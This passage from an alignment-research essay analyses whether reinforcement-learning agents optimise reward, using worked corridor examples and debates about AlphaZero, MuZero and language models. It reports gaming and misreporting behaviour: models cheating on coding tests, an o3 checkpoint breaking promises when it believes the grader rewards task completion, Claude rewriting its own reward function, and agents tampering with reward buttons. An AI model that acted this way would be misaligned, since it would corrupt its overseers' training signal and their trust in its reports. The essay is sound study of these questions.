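$c$ is +1 when the coin is to the right and −1 when it is to the left, so $u$ measures how strongly the agent follows the coin, and $v$ measures its tendency to go right regardless of the coin. In training $c$ is always +1, so $u$ and $v$ receive identical updates. After the rewarded step both are 0.5, $d$ is 1 and the probability is 0.731 again. With the coin on the left, $d$ is $-0.5+0.5=0$, and the agent moves at random. If $v$ had started slightly higher than $u$, further training in the same corridor would have preserved the difference, and the agent would be more likely to move right, away from the coin.

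Turner makes the general point that selecting for reward selects equally strongly for whatever goes along with reward in training. On this view, an agent that walks to the wall has learned exactly what its training strengthened, which makes it harder to call this goal misgeneralization.

We can check Turner's second claim with the same formula. Adding a constant to a utility function doesn't change how it ranks outcomes. But if we add 1 to both rewards in the one-step corridor, so that the reward is 2 for right and 1 for left, a step left now raises the probability of going left to 0.731, even though left is still the worse action. A single update therefore depends on more than the ranking of the actions. The constant doesn't affect the average update, since the expected change in $h_R$ is 0.25 with either pair of rewards. I think this is why the two sides of the dispute can seem to be describing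 the same algorithm. Reward is only a multiplier in each update, but on average the updates move the policy towards higher expected reward. Turner also gives the example of reward shaping, where designers reward intermediate steps that they don't value in themselves.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a text on training language models with reinforcement learning, shows how naturally people describe a model as pursuing reward. In its example, a model earns one reward for a correct answer and another for putting the answer in the required box. While the problems are too hard, the format reward climbs to its maximum and accuracy stays near zero, which the text explains by saying that the model "will chase" whichever reward it can reach. The update rule predicts the same curves without assuming that the model pursues anything. If no sampled answer is correct, the correctness reward adds nothing to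 any multiplier, so training strengthens only the boxing.

An update can also strengthen reasoning that the designers did not mean to encourage. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, every training response ended in an honest answer, yet the trained model cheated more on coding tests. In their reasoning, 50% of those responses mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests and 20% identified a test as incorrect. A plausible explanation is that training made this kind of reasoning more common along with the honest answers.

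### The reward button

In Turner's central example, a trainer presses a reward button each time a robot puts trash in a can. The robot's network is presumably computing things about trash and cans at the time, so the reward strengthens those computations. Later the robot learns that the button causes the updates and considers pressing it. Turner questions why it would, since its decisions come from computations about trash, and pressing the button would reinforce button-pressing without putting any trash in the can. A robot that cared about clean floors would have a reason to leave the button alone. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, adds that the robot might still want control of the button to stop others from changing its values, but he counts that as power-seeking rather than reward-seeking.

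Turner accepts that the outcome would be different if the robot happened to press the button early, while exploring. He would keep the button away from the robot until it can foresee the effect of pressing it. The corridor example shows why this concession matters a good deal.

Suppose a button in cell 0 pays 10 and ends the episode, and the coin stays in cell 9. An agent that starts in cell 4 and moves at random reaches the button before the coin in five episodes out of nine. If it happens to walk straight to the coin in its first episode, the return is 0.656. With $\alpha=1$, the five steps right raise the preference for right and lower the preference for left by $0.656\times5\times0.5=1.64$ each. The agent then goes right with probability 0.964 in every cell, and its chance of reaching the button first is about two in a million. If it had instead walked straight to the button, in four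 steps left, the return would have been 7.29 and the agent would have gone left almost every time afterwards. The learning rate here is unrealistically large, but smaller steps in the same direction add up. Whether the agent ends up avoiding the button therefore depends on what it happened to do first.

In the comments on the essay, the researcher Wei Dai described another route to reward-seeking. Suppose a curious agent can see its reward as a number in its input. It notices that the number depends on its behavior and considers whether raising it deliberately would be good or bad. Even if its answer is "bad", a small change towards "good" would increase future reward, so training has a gradient in that direction. Pope answered that the algorithm can't find that change, since without a trial in that direction there is nothing to reinforce. Matthew Gray thought the gradient was there and pointed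 towards caring more about reward.

The derivation above suggests that both are right, but about different quantities. The *expected* gradient includes every episode the policy could produce, and a softmax policy gives each of them some probability, but the algorithm's actual update includes only the episodes that were sampled. With a two-in-a-million chance of a press, ten thousand episodes will almost certainly contain none, so Pope's point holds in practice. It would not hold if the agent already tried the rewarding behavior now and then.

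### Selection, evolution and Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected that in a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world, a policy of choosing whatever it expects to lead to reward will tend to outperform a policy of trying to complete the task. Gradient descent favors policies that perform better, so he expects it to find reward-seeking ones over time.

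Turner replied that this argument proves too much. Evolution selected for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of its genes that an organism leaves through itself and its relatives, but it produced humans who care about food, friends and children. So "we select for X" does not imply "we get something that optimizes X". He also asked why thoughts about reward should be more likely than other thoughts to become motivations. If a robot puts away trash in a blue room, nobody expects it to end up motivated by blue walls.

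The evolution case refutes the inference as a matter of logic, and Turner is careful to claim little more than that, but it is weaker evidence about how probable the outcome is. Christiano replied that human brains seem to do a lot besides search for reward, that humans do have a fairly strong desire for fit grandchildren, and that more selection would strengthen it. He added that if one model has a lower training loss than another, that alone is a strong reason to expect it.

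We can work out how strong this reason is in a small case. The coin lies at a random end of the corridor, and the agent chooses one end. In nine out of ten training episodes, the coin's end gives a reward of 1. In the tenth, a fault moves the reward to the other end. A display in the corridor shows which end will give the reward, and stands in for an accurate internal forecast of reward. The agent's preference is now $d=u\,c+m\,\ell$, where $\ell$ is the display's direction and $m$ measures how strongly the agent follows it. Both weights start at 0.

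Half the time the agent picks the rewarded end, and the update then raises each weight by 0.5 if its clue pointed there and lowers it by 0.5 if its clue pointed to the other end. The display always pointed to the rewarded end, so the average update to $m$ is $0.5\times0.5=0.25$. The coin pointed there nine times in ten, so the average update to $u$ is $0.25\times(0.9-0.1)=0.2$. Training does favor the reward-tracking weight, as Christiano says. Without the fault, both updates are 0.25 and that advantage disappears. It also disappears if the policy can't observe anything that reveals the fault.

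The remaining disagreement is therefore about how often reward differs from success at the task in real training. Christiano thinks this happens constantly unless the designers take “extraordinary pains” over the reward. Lukas Finnveden, also in the comments, gave the example of a model trained on human ratings, which can almost always score slightly higher by working out what the rater will like. Byrnes agreed that this is an advantage but didn't think it decisive, since regularization, which penalizes complicated solutions, could favor a policy that earns slightly less. Christiano and Finnveden seem to me to have the stronger case for systems with human or learned graders, and Turner for the corridor with a working coin sensor.

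### Incomplete exploration

Some reinforcement learning algorithms provably converge on a policy that is optimal for the reward function. If these convergence proofs described real training, the final policy would maximize reward. Turner thinks they don't, and uses value iteration to explain why. The algorithm keeps a table with a value for every state and repeatedly passes each state's value back to its neighbors. If there is a very rewarding drug on the other side of the world, its value reaches the agent's location after enough passes, and the agent sets off to take it.

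In the corridor with the button, value iteration gives walking left from cell 4 a value of $10\times0.9^3=7.29$ and walking right a value of 0.656. It sends the agent left regardless of what the agent has tried, because it sweeps over every cell in the table. The policy-gradient agent that found the coin first would almost never reach the button. Turner argues that an agent in the real world cannot visit everything, because one that tried every action at least once would soon kill itself. He adds that a real-world agent won't try seizing its own reward signal either, and so concludes that the theorems don't apply “even in spirit”.

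Byrnes agreed that incomplete exploration is important here. Designers will want an agent that can foresee the result of dropping an anvil on its head and avoid doing it. Such an agent could also foresee that a drug would change what it wants, and avoid the drug for the same reason. If it had come to value the task early on, while task and reward still coincided, it might deliberately avoid situations that would teach it to prefer reward.

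Christiano doubted that incomplete exploration leads an agent to learn the task instead of the reward, unless the two match perfectly in practice. The faulty corridor partly supports him. Suppose the agent already follows the coin 99% of the time. In the faulty episodes, the average push towards the rewarded end is $0.99\times0.01$, or about 0.01, against 0.25 for an untrained agent. Training corrects the habit 25 times more slowly, but it still succeeds because the agent tries the rewarded end in about one episode per thousand. The chance of trying the button in cell 0 is only two in a million. Incomplete exploration therefore protects the agent from distant temptations much more than from nearby ones, and Turner's essay is mostly about distant ones.

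Daniel Filan raised a different difficulty in the comments. He argued that training in a complicated environment should reinforce trying new things in case they turn out well, and that this habit pushes the agent towards whatever gives reward. Turner thought agents would refine the habit into trying new things that don't obviously threaten their current values. He offered this as a plausible story, and neither had experimental evidence.

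### Was it new, and how far does it reach?

Evan Hubinger, first author of the 2019 paper on learned optimization, replied that the paper was already “extremely explicit” that nobody knew how to get an agent to optimize a specified reward function. Chris van Merwijk, a co-author, thought the paper already contained the whole basic idea. Turner objected that the paper calls the reward function a “base objective” when it need not be an objective, and that it reasons about what training selects without tracing the updates. Van Merwijk considered this a matter of terminology, and pointed out that the paper's account of deception makes no sense unless training merely reinforces existing computations.

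Hubinger and van Merwijk are right about the general point, since "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) separates a base objective from a mesa-objective and so already denies that the two must coincide. The paper leaves open whether a learned system will pursue reward, but Turner goes further and predicts that it probably won't strongly optimize any reward signal.

Byrnes would have weakened that part from "won't try to maximize reward" to "won't necessarily", and would have limited the discussion to a particular class of model-based algorithms. He was reluctant to say anything about reinforcement learning agents in general, since the term covers almost any way of posing a task as optimization. The softer wording fits the corridor calculations better, because the same algorithm produced both button-pressers and coin-followers there.

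Turner himself narrowed the claim in a different way. A note at the top of the essay, dated 18 September 2023, limits it to model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and the more elaborate PPO. The original text suggested that the key lessons also apply to model-based set-ups.

Under the narrower reading, the essay applies to few of the agents that have a reward predictor. The corridor planner has no policy for reward to reinforce. MuZero's policy learns to copy its search, and Turner and his critics have a separate dispute, about AlphaZero, over whether an agent that searches optimizes reward. DreamerV3 is an in-between case because its policy learns from an update much like the one above, with imagined returns in the multiplier. Its reward predictor has the same role as Turner's button-presser.

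In *2025-Era “Reward Hacking” Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025), Turner withdrew one of his supporting arguments, that an agent learns about reward too late for reward-seeking to become its main goal. Language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they can have thoughts of seeking it from the start, which training can then strengthen. He now considers reward optimization more probable than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously.

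### A planner inside the policy

The claim doesn't hold even when limited to model-free training, according to Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, because a model-free algorithm can train a network that plans. In his example, only one of two levers gives a reward. A simple network with no input learns to pull the left lever. If the designers freeze its weights and switch the reward to the other lever, it keeps pulling left. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, can adapt with its weights frozen if it has trained through many such switches and can see its past rewards. After a switch, it pulls the wrong lever several times, gets no reward and changes to the other one.

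Suppose the good lever gives a reward on 75% of pulls and the bad one on 25%, and there is a 1% chance that the levers have just swapped. The odds of a swap start at 1 to 99, and each unrewarded pull of the old lever multiplies them by $0.75/0.25=3$. After four unrewarded pulls in a row, the odds are 81 to 99 and the old lever is still the better choice. After five, they are 243 to 99 and it is better to switch. A frozen network that switches this way must have something that works like a reward estimate, which it updates from observed rewards and uses to choose. By the definitions used here, that estimate is part of its decision objective, even though the network has no reward head and its designers never wrote a planner.

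Branwen also notes that one could replace such a network with a simple rule that switches after a fixed number of failures. The behavior would be much the same, so an observer couldn't easily tell whether the agent was using an estimate.

I think this is a good objection to Turner's first claim as worded, but it doesn't establish the opposite. Getting reward is the whole task in the lever game, so the network never has to choose between the two, and the game can't show whether it is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. Training also has to give the network some use for an estimate of reward. In the training corridor the coin never moves, so a policy that kept track of where reward had come from would get no more of it.

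A theorem from 2025 may appear to settle whether capable policies have planners inside. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider agents that receive a goal as an input, such as reaching one state and then another. The agent must be competent at all goals of up to $n$ successive sub-goals, in the sense that its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable chance. Richens and colleagues prove that its policy then determines an estimate $\hat P_{ss'}(a)$ of the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, with

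$$\big|\hat P_{ss'}(a)-P_{ss'}(a)\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof uses either-or goals. The agent must choose an alternative that it can achieve nearly as often as the best agent could, so each choice reveals something about the odds of success. Suppose that a step right in the corridor succeeds with probability 0.8 and that the agent handles goals of up to 51 sub-goals with $\delta=0.1$. The policy then reveals that probability to within about 0.084. The result holds for any training method and architecture, as long as the environment is finite, fully observed and unchanging and every state is reachable from every other. Richens and colleagues also prove that the policy need not reveal anything if the agent is optimal only at goals for the next step.

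The theorem supports half of Branwen's case, since the policy of a policy-gradient agent that is good at many long goals contains enough information to simulate its environment. But the environments in the theorem have no reward function, and the proof recovers only transition probabilities, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a reward predictor inside the policy. It also does not show that the agent *plans* with the dynamics information, only that an outsider could extract it.

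Richens and colleagues also take the agent's goals as given. They infer a world model from the agent's policy and goal, and contrast this with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goal from the policy and a world model. Neither method can determine from the policy alone whether the agent's goal is reward. The theorem doesn't apply to a corridor agent that always walks right anyway, because that agent cannot take on any other goal.

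### Whether trained policies pursue reward itself

The best recent evidence comes from language models. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training and finetuned copies of them on invented documents about what the model's grader, the process that scores its outputs, rewards and what its developers want. One copy read that the grader rewards finishing the task and the developers prefer honesty, and the other read the reverse. A late checkpoint broke an explicit promise in order to finish the task 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint the figures were 40% and 24%. Fixed habits alone can't easily explain this, and it suggests that reinforcement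 learning can make a policy depend on its beliefs about reward. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, these checkpoints also reasoned openly about graders in 30–32% of transcripts, so the trials that Pope thought were missing are common here. Other evidence supports Turner on the narrower matter of reward tampering. In an earlier Anthropic experiment that tried to lead Claude towards rewriting its own reward function, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. Højmark and colleagues do not separate models that want the grader's approval for its own sake from models that want it as a means to something else, and breaking a promise in order to finish a task is not choosing reward *over* the task. Their result is evidence against the idea that reward is irrelevant to what trained policies pursue, but it does not test Turner's prediction about reward optimizers.

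## What a planning agent maximises

Branwen's lever-pulling network has to develop its planner during training. In AlphaZero and MuZero the programmers wrote the planner themselves, so nobody disputes that these agents search for the move with the highest score. Turner and Branwen argued in online comments about what that score represents, and Byrnes proposed a third view there that describes most real searches better than either of theirs.

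### Turner and Branwen on AlphaZero

Branwen asked in what sense tree search and backward induction do *not* optimise reward. Backward induction works back from the end of a game to find the best move at each earlier point. Turner granted that these algorithms do optimise reward. Turner later explained that he had meant a search that applies the reward itself at the ends of its simulated sequences. His example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

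Turner gives a different answer for AlphaZero. Its search scores most positions with a value predictor (the "leaf node evaluator", in his words) trained on past results. He thinks such a system may pursue something that correlated with reward in the past, "like winning or capturing pieces or something stranger". He would agree with Branwen if most of the optimisation came from searching directly on reward. He also denied that the lesson of his 2022 essay applies only to model-free agents.

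Branwen replied that the evaluator network's errors are temporary. Given enough simulations, the tree grows until every line of play ends in a finished game, where the rules determine the outcome, so the network's mistakes no longer affect the search's result. He calls the network a cache, a store of earlier results that saves computing them again, and adding a cache to a function doesn't change what the function computes.

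His evidence is that tree-search programs for Go and chess were known for giving up territory or pieces when ahead, to make the win safer, and for taking big risks when behind. They received reward for winning and none for the margin, so they gave up margin whenever that helped them win.

Suppose a safe line in Go wins by 1 point 98% of the time, an ambitious line wins by 20 points 90% of the time, and both lose by 5 points otherwise. With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the safe line is worth 0.96 and the ambitious one 0.80, but by expected margin the safe line is worth 0.88 points and the ambitious one 17.5. A program that keeps choosing safe lines is therefore maximising something close to the chance of winning.

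But AlphaZero's value predictor learned from results, so it would prefer the safe line even without search. The behaviour shows that the predictor learned the result rather than the margin, but not that search corrected a predictor that had learned something else. Winning is also on Turner's own list of things the system might pursue. Early tree-search programs aren't a counterexample to him either. They typically scored a position by playing more or less random moves to the end of the game and recording who won, so their simulations ended in real results, which is the kind of search Turner concedes.

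### Byrnes on the learned value

Byrnes argues that a planning agent is trying, in the sense of planning with foresight, to maximise its learned value function. When the agent imagines a possible future, it usually evaluates that future with the learned value function rather than the true reward function. AlphaZero does this except close to the end of a game.

Byrnes expects the same of much more capable agents. Suppose one of them has a half-formed idea for a new kind of microscope and is deciding whether to pursue it. He can't imagine how anyone would build an external reward function that accepts an idea like that as input, but he can easily imagine a learned value function that does.

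Byrnes says that whether the learned value eventually converges to the true reward function depends on the algorithm and the environment. He expects advanced agents to work in an environment that keeps changing, where there are far too many possible actions to try them all and some actions are irreversible. In such an environment, the learned value may never match the reward.

### The corridor at five search depths

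All three positions involve claims about a search score, so we can test them in the corridor. Suppose the agent has a perfect dynamics model and the reward predictor with $w=1$, which is correct wherever the coin lies. The coin is now in cell 1, but the value predictor still gives the outputs it learned in training, when the coin was always in cell 9: 0.729 for cell 5, 0.590 for cell 3, and so on down to 0.430 for cell 0.

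A search of depth $d$ scores a plan as MuZero's search does, by adding $d$ steps of predicted reward to the learned value of the last cell, discounted by $\gamma^d$. The agent again compares walking straight left with walking straight right. At depth 2, walking left ends in cell 2 without any predicted reward, so its score is $0.81\times0.531=0.430$. Walking right ends in cell 6 and scores $0.81\times0.81=0.656$. At depth 3, the left plan reaches the coin and its score rises to 0.81.

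| Depth | Score, left | What it consists of | Score, right | What it consists of | First move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.531 | Learned value of cell 3 | 0.656 | Learned value of cell 5 | right |
| 2 | 0.430 | Learned value of cell 2 | 0.656 | Learned value of cell 6 | right |
| 3 | 0.810 | Predicted reward | 0.656 | Learned value of cell 7 | left |
| 4 | 0.810 | Predicted reward | 0.656 | Learned value of cell 8 | left |
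| 5 | 0.810 | Predicted reward | 0 | Predicted reward | left |

At depths 1 and 2, Byrnes is right. Both scores are discounted learned values, and the perfect reward predictor doesn't affect the choice because it outputs 0 for every cell the search reaches. Turner's denial is also right, since the agent passes up an available reward and heads for the wall. Searching two steps instead of one makes matters worse, lowering the score for left from 0.531 to 0.430, because the second step takes the agent further from where the coin used to be.

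At depth 5 Branwen is right. The search reaches the end of both plans, so the agent chooses between them by predicted reward alone and no longer uses the learned value. Turner would agree, at least if the search used the designers' rule instead of a predictor, because that is the case he describes as explicit search on an explicit reward.

Depths 3 and 4 don't fit any of the positions neatly. The agent gets the coin, but it does so by comparing a predicted reward on the left with a leftover value on the right, where there is nothing to collect. Suppose the designers make the coin worth 0.8 at test and the reward predictor outputs 0.8 for it. Left now scores 0.648, so the agent goes right at depths 3 and 4 but still goes left at depth 5. A test with the original coin would not show this difference, because the agent goes left at all three depths.

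The value predictor can also be thought of as a cache in the shallow searches, but it has not been updated since the coin moved. Adding a cache leaves a function unchanged only while the cache's entries are correct.

So far the corridor agent has carried out its first plan to the end. MuZero instead searches again before every move, which changes the depth-2 agent's behaviour. The agent walks right to cell 7, where its search reaches the wall for the first time and finds a predicted reward of 0 there. Left now scores 0.590 and right scores 0, so it steps back to cell 6. From cell 6 the search no longer reaches the wall, and right scores 0.81 against 0.531 for left. The agent moves back and forth between the two cells and reaches neither the wall nor the coin. An observer would struggle to attribute any goal to it, although its decision objective is well defined.

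### How much of a real search is learned value

The learned value enters the score with weight $\gamma^d$. At the corridor's discount of 0.9, that weight is 0.73 at depth 3 and 0.12 at depth 20, so a moderately deep search removes most of the learned value's influence. Real agents usually have discounts much closer to 1. With DreamerV3's discount of 0.997, the weight takes 231 steps to fall to one half.

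MuZero's Atari search runs 50 simulations, and each adds one step to the tree, so no line can be longer than 50 steps. At a discount of 0.997, a value 50 steps away would keep 86% of its weight. In a game that gives the same reward at every step, 50 steps of predicted reward would make up only 14% of the total score, and the value predictor would supply the rest. Most simulated lines are much shorter, which raises the value predictor's share further.

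In the board games, the value predictor alone scores any line that stops before the game ends. In Go, the first two moves can be played in 129,960 ways (361 × 360), and the 800 simulations that MuZero and AlphaZero run for each move cover at most 0.6% of them. The policy steers the search to the promising ones, which is why the programs play so well. But except near the end of the game, a single search can't come close to covering the true game tree that Branwen describes.

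### What the search converges on

Branwen's argument also concerns training, where the system has much longer to correct its estimates. The corridor shows how training could remove the stale values, as Branwen says it would. Suppose the coin stays in cell 1 and the agent updates its learned values by value iteration. The first round raises cell 2 from 0.531 to 1, because the coin is one step away. The second raises cell 3 from 0.590 to 0.9. A one-step search from cell 4 then scores left at 0.81 and right at 0.656, so even the shallowest planner goes to the coin.

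The example depends on updating every cell, which is where Byrnes's objection applies. Suppose a door shuts behind the agent when it first steps right from cell 4, and the designers never reset the corridor. The depth-2 agent goes through and gets no further experience of cells 2 and 3, whose values needed correcting. It could still correct those values by simulating the cells in its dynamics model, which is perfect here, but a learned model is seldom that accurate for places the agent has hardly visited.

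The claim that search converges on the true game tree is weakest when an agent has to learn its model. AlphaZero has the rules, so the claim is correct for it in the limit. MuZero learns its model, so a deeper search converges on whatever that model predicts.

Branwen himself has explained why the two may differ. Discussing a network trained on Othello, he argued that a fully optimised agent needs to model the world only as far as this helps it get reward. He imagined a version of Othello in which pressing a button on the first move wins the game. The optimal agent would learn to press the button and nothing else about Othello. By the same reasoning, a fully trained corridor agent does not need an accurate model of cells 0 to 3, since the coin was always on the right during training. When the coin moves, a deep search to the left relies on predictions that may be inaccurate, because the agent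 did not need them in training.

In the same discussion, Turner asked for evidence that practical training comes close to such a limit. Branwen granted that most deep reinforcement learning agents won't converge fully outside simple problems, and he expected large general models to keep much of the knowledge they don't need. Incomplete convergence supports his claim about search, because the agent keeps a better model, but it weakens his claim that the value estimates end up correct.

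Even with a perfect dynamics model, deeper search removes one kind of error and adds another. Let the value predictor be wrong by at most $\varepsilon_V$ and the reward predictor by at most $\varepsilon_r$. Compare a plan's score with the return it would really bring if the agent acted perfectly after the last planned step. The two differ by at most

$$\gamma^{d}\,\varepsilon_V+\varepsilon_r\,\frac{1-\gamma^{d}}{1-\gamma}$$

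The first term comes from the error in the learned value and shrinks with depth. The second adds one reward error per step and grows towards $\varepsilon_r/(1-\gamma)$. Searching deeper lowers the total only if $\varepsilon_V$ is larger than $\varepsilon_r/(1-\gamma)$.

With the coin in cell 1, the corridor's value predictor is wrong by at most 0.469, at cells 2 and 8. Cell 0 is excluded because it lies behind the coin, where no plan goes. If the reward predictor were perfect, deeper search could only tighten the worst-case guarantee. If it were off by up to 0.05 per step, the second term would approach 0.5 as the search deepened, and the guarantee would get slightly worse with each step. At a discount of 0.997, depth would help only if the reward error were less than 1/333 of the value error.

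Errors in the dynamics model add to this problem. Practitioners complain that these errors compound over simulated steps, and *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the problem as anecdotally much worse than in model-free methods. In theory, the paper notes, errors propagate no worse in model-based learning and sometimes better. Agents like MuZero don't learn to predict the screen or the board. Researchers often train such models on substitutes such as reward prediction, and the paper gives counterexamples in which these substitutes fail. Searching deeper in such a model may not bring the agent any closer to the real consequences of an action.

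### Observed reward, predicted reward and learned value

The word "reward" refers to several quantities in this debate, and the corridor with a button shows how they differ. Suppose the coin is back in cell 9 and a button in cell 0 gives a reward of 10. The agent has never pressed the button, and its reward predictor still has $w=1$ and responds only to coins.

Stepping from cell 1 onto the button in cell 0 would give an *observed reward* of 10, but the *predicted reward* is 0. The *learned value* of cell 0 is 0.430, which reflects only the distance to the coin. A search of any depth therefore prefers walking right, with a score of 0.656, although walking left would bring a return of 7.29. At depth 5, the winning plan's score includes no learned value, so the agent maximises predicted reward exactly, yet it gets less than a tenth of the available return.

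No planner can maximise observed reward directly, because planning compares steps that the agent hasn't taken. Branwen uses "reward" to mean the result according to the rules, which is accurate for AlphaZero at the end of the game. He extends the argument to model-based agents in general, but their search maximises predicted reward plus learned value.

Turner's position has the opposite weakness. He infers from the learned evaluator that the system doesn't optimise reward, but a learned evaluator can be accurate. In the training corridor, the value predictor outputs the true discounted return for every cell. An agent that maximises this output gets as much reward as one that searches to the end, and the two behave differently only after the coin moves. Part of the dispute is about words, as Turner acknowledged. He asks whether a system "cares about" reward, but a search score can only settle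 what the agent's decision objective is. For nearly all positions in AlphaZero's games, that objective is the learned value, as Byrnes says.

### Do better planners optimise reward more closely?

Seth Herd, who studied dopamine as a cognitive neuroscientist, argued that Turner's claim fails for the most worrying systems. He distinguishes agents that act from trained habit, agents that predict the outcomes of their actions and choose among them, and agents that first select a future state and then plan how to reach it. He thinks reward becomes the target of the more capable kinds, and that the better an agent plans, the more strictly and accurately it will optimise future reward.

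People seem to be a counterexample. They sacrifice themselves for others, and most say they would refuse to enter the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give them a simulated life of perfect experiences. Herd's explanation is that humans do optimise reward, but badly. They imagine a few striking outcomes and roughly average how rewarding each seems, rather than adding up all the reward they can expect. The suffering of the family left behind is so vivid that it outweighs a great many pleasant moments inside the machine, whereas a more careful reasoner would be more likely to enter.

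The table of search depths supports part of this. When the corridor agent searches five steps ahead instead of two, it follows predicted reward rather than stale values and goes to the coin instead of the wall, with no further learning. Longer and more accurate planning does make an agent rely less on values it learned earlier. But deeper search does not help with the button, because the planner's forecast there is wrong. Herd's conclusion also needs the premise that a more capable agent's reward predictor becomes accurate about rewards it has never received. That is plausible for an agent that understands how its training works, but it is a claim about learning and generalisation rather than planning.

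Herd's human example also allows a second reading. The person who refuses the machine judges that future by what they value now, and on Byrnes's account that judgement is itself what they maximise, so there is no further quantity they are failing to compute. Herd said his argument was theoretical. He also thinks that some systems will optimise reward and others won't, and that careful design could prevent it.

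### Two predictions

Two predictions from these debates are specific enough to test. Jacob Cannell made the first about EfficientZero, a version of MuZero designed to learn from little experience. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, had asked whether such an agent would eventually tamper with its own reward if it became knowledgeable enough. Cannell expected that EfficientZero might take an action that directly triggers the true reward signal, because it considers plans up to its limited horizon and carries out the one with the most reward. If something instead corrupts the agent's value predictions, much as a drug acts on a human brain, he expected more human-like behaviour. The agent would avoid the trap to the extent that its model predicted no true reward would follow, and could otherwise fall into it.

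The first case implies that EfficientZero would also take a reward that changes its later behaviour. Its search scores every plan with the current predictors and does not account for how training will later change them. Byrnes's agent avoids a drug because it foresees that the drug would change what it wants. This requires a model of its own future learning, which MuZero's equations do not include.

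Suppose the corridor agent presses the button once by accident, and its reward predictor learns to output 10 there while the value predictor stays as it was. At depth 3, walking left ends in cell 1 and scores only 0.349, so the agent goes right to the coin. At depth 4, the search reaches the button and left scores 7.29, so the agent goes there in the next episode. Branwen stresses this speed as an advantage of planning. A planner can change course after a single reward, while a model-free agent usually needs many episodes to undo a habit. This weakens Turner's button argument, because a long record of rewarded coin-collecting does not stop the agent from going to the button once the reward predictor forecasts its reward and the search reaches it.

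A commenter on Turner's essay proposed an experiment that would nearly test this. An agent does a simple task near its starting point in a grid. Later in the episode, an automatic system in another part of the grid sets a row of buttons whose pattern determines the reward. In 99% of episodes the pattern matches whether the agent did the task, and in the rest it is random. The agent can change the buttons, but it has to learn which patterns are rewarded. The commenter expected an ordinary gradient-trained agent to learn the task and leave the buttons alone, provided that careless changes usually brought a very bad reward. Under the same conditions, he expected a sizeable fraction of agents like EfficientZero to learn to manipulate the buttons. Turner said these sounded somewhat like predictions he would make. Nobody appears to have run the experiment with EfficientZero, and Cannell's prediction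 seems to remain untested.

The second prediction came from a writer who goes by Max H. Turner had studied a simulated mouse trained with a model-free method to find cheese in mazes. The cheese was always near the top right corner in training, and the mouse often went to that corner afterwards even when the cheese was elsewhere. Max H guessed that a policy trained with Dreamer would look more like a maximiser of the reward function. He argued that Dreamer's developers had worked hard on an algorithm that produces such maximisers, whereas the people who trained the mouse only needed policies good enough to study.

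Max H gave even odds that a larger Dreamer agent would get the cheese in more than 90% of test mazes, and about a 20% chance that it would do so in more than 99%. Turner expected policies trained with DreamerV3 to still miss the cheese sometimes. He would have been somewhat surprised by a rate above 90% and very surprised by one above 99%. They would have learned little from a rate of 80%. They discussed a bet, but no result seems to have followed.

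Turner added that the case would be substantially different if DreamerV3 planned with its world model while acting, a qualification that matters more than the percentages. Max H confirmed that DreamerV3 doesn't do this. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) makes the same distinction between using a learned model to improve acting and using it to improve learning.

In the corridor, a stronger training algorithm would not make a policy any more likely to learn to pursue the coin rather than to go right. In the mouse's mazes, the cheese was near the corner but not always in it, so a policy that went for the cheese would have collected slightly more reward. A stronger algorithm could exploit that difference more fully, which somewhat supports Max H's guess.

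## What the reward predictor has learned to predict

A planner that searches to the end of its plans maximises predicted reward, but two planners can make identical predictions throughout training and still be predicting different things. Asking what a prediction is about assumes that it works like a belief, which can be true or false. There is a good case for that, although the prediction can still guide action as a desire would.

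### Belief and desire

Philosophers often distinguish beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. In Elizabeth Anscombe's 1957 example, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and the man buys margarine, he has made a mistake in his shopping. If the detective records butter when the man bought margarine, the mistake is in the record. A belief is like the record because it has to match the world, while a desire is like the list because the world can fail to satisfy it without making it false.

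By this test a reward predictor is a belief, because the learning algorithm corrects it when its forecast is false. Suppose the corridor predictor gives the coin and the right wall a weight of 0.5 each, and the agent walks to the wall when the coin is elsewhere. The predictor forecasts a reward of 0.5, but the observed reward is 0. One gradient step on the squared error, with a learning rate of 0.1, lowers the wall's weight to 0.4.

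The planner then uses the corrected number to decide where to walk, which seems to be the role of a desire. In *Desire as belief* (1988), the philosopher David Lewis defended the view, named after David Hume, that only desires move us and beliefs just tell us how to satisfy them. A Humean would say that the predictor holds the agent's beliefs about where reward is, and that the programmers supplied the desire when they wrote the code that picks the highest score. SPOWL fits this description well, because its planner seeks high predicted reward and limits predicted cost, although both predictions are learned.

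Lewis's opponents hold that some beliefs are already desires, so that wanting something just is believing it to be good. *Desire Beyond Belief* gives his version of their thesis: a rational agent's degree of desire for a proposition $A$ always matches its degree of belief in a related proposition, $\mathring{A}$, which we can read as "$A$ would be good". If $V$ stands for degree of desire and $C$ for degree of belief,

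$$V(A)=C(\mathring{A})$$

Lewis argued that this equation can't continue to hold as an agent learns. His argument also assumes Invariance, the premise that learning that $A$ is true doesn't change how much one desires it. If the equation still holds after the agent learns $A$, its desire for $A$ is then $C(\mathring{A}\mid A)$. By Invariance, this must equal its earlier desire, $C(\mathring{A})$. So $A$ and $\mathring{A}$ must be independent, and must remain so whatever else the agent learns.

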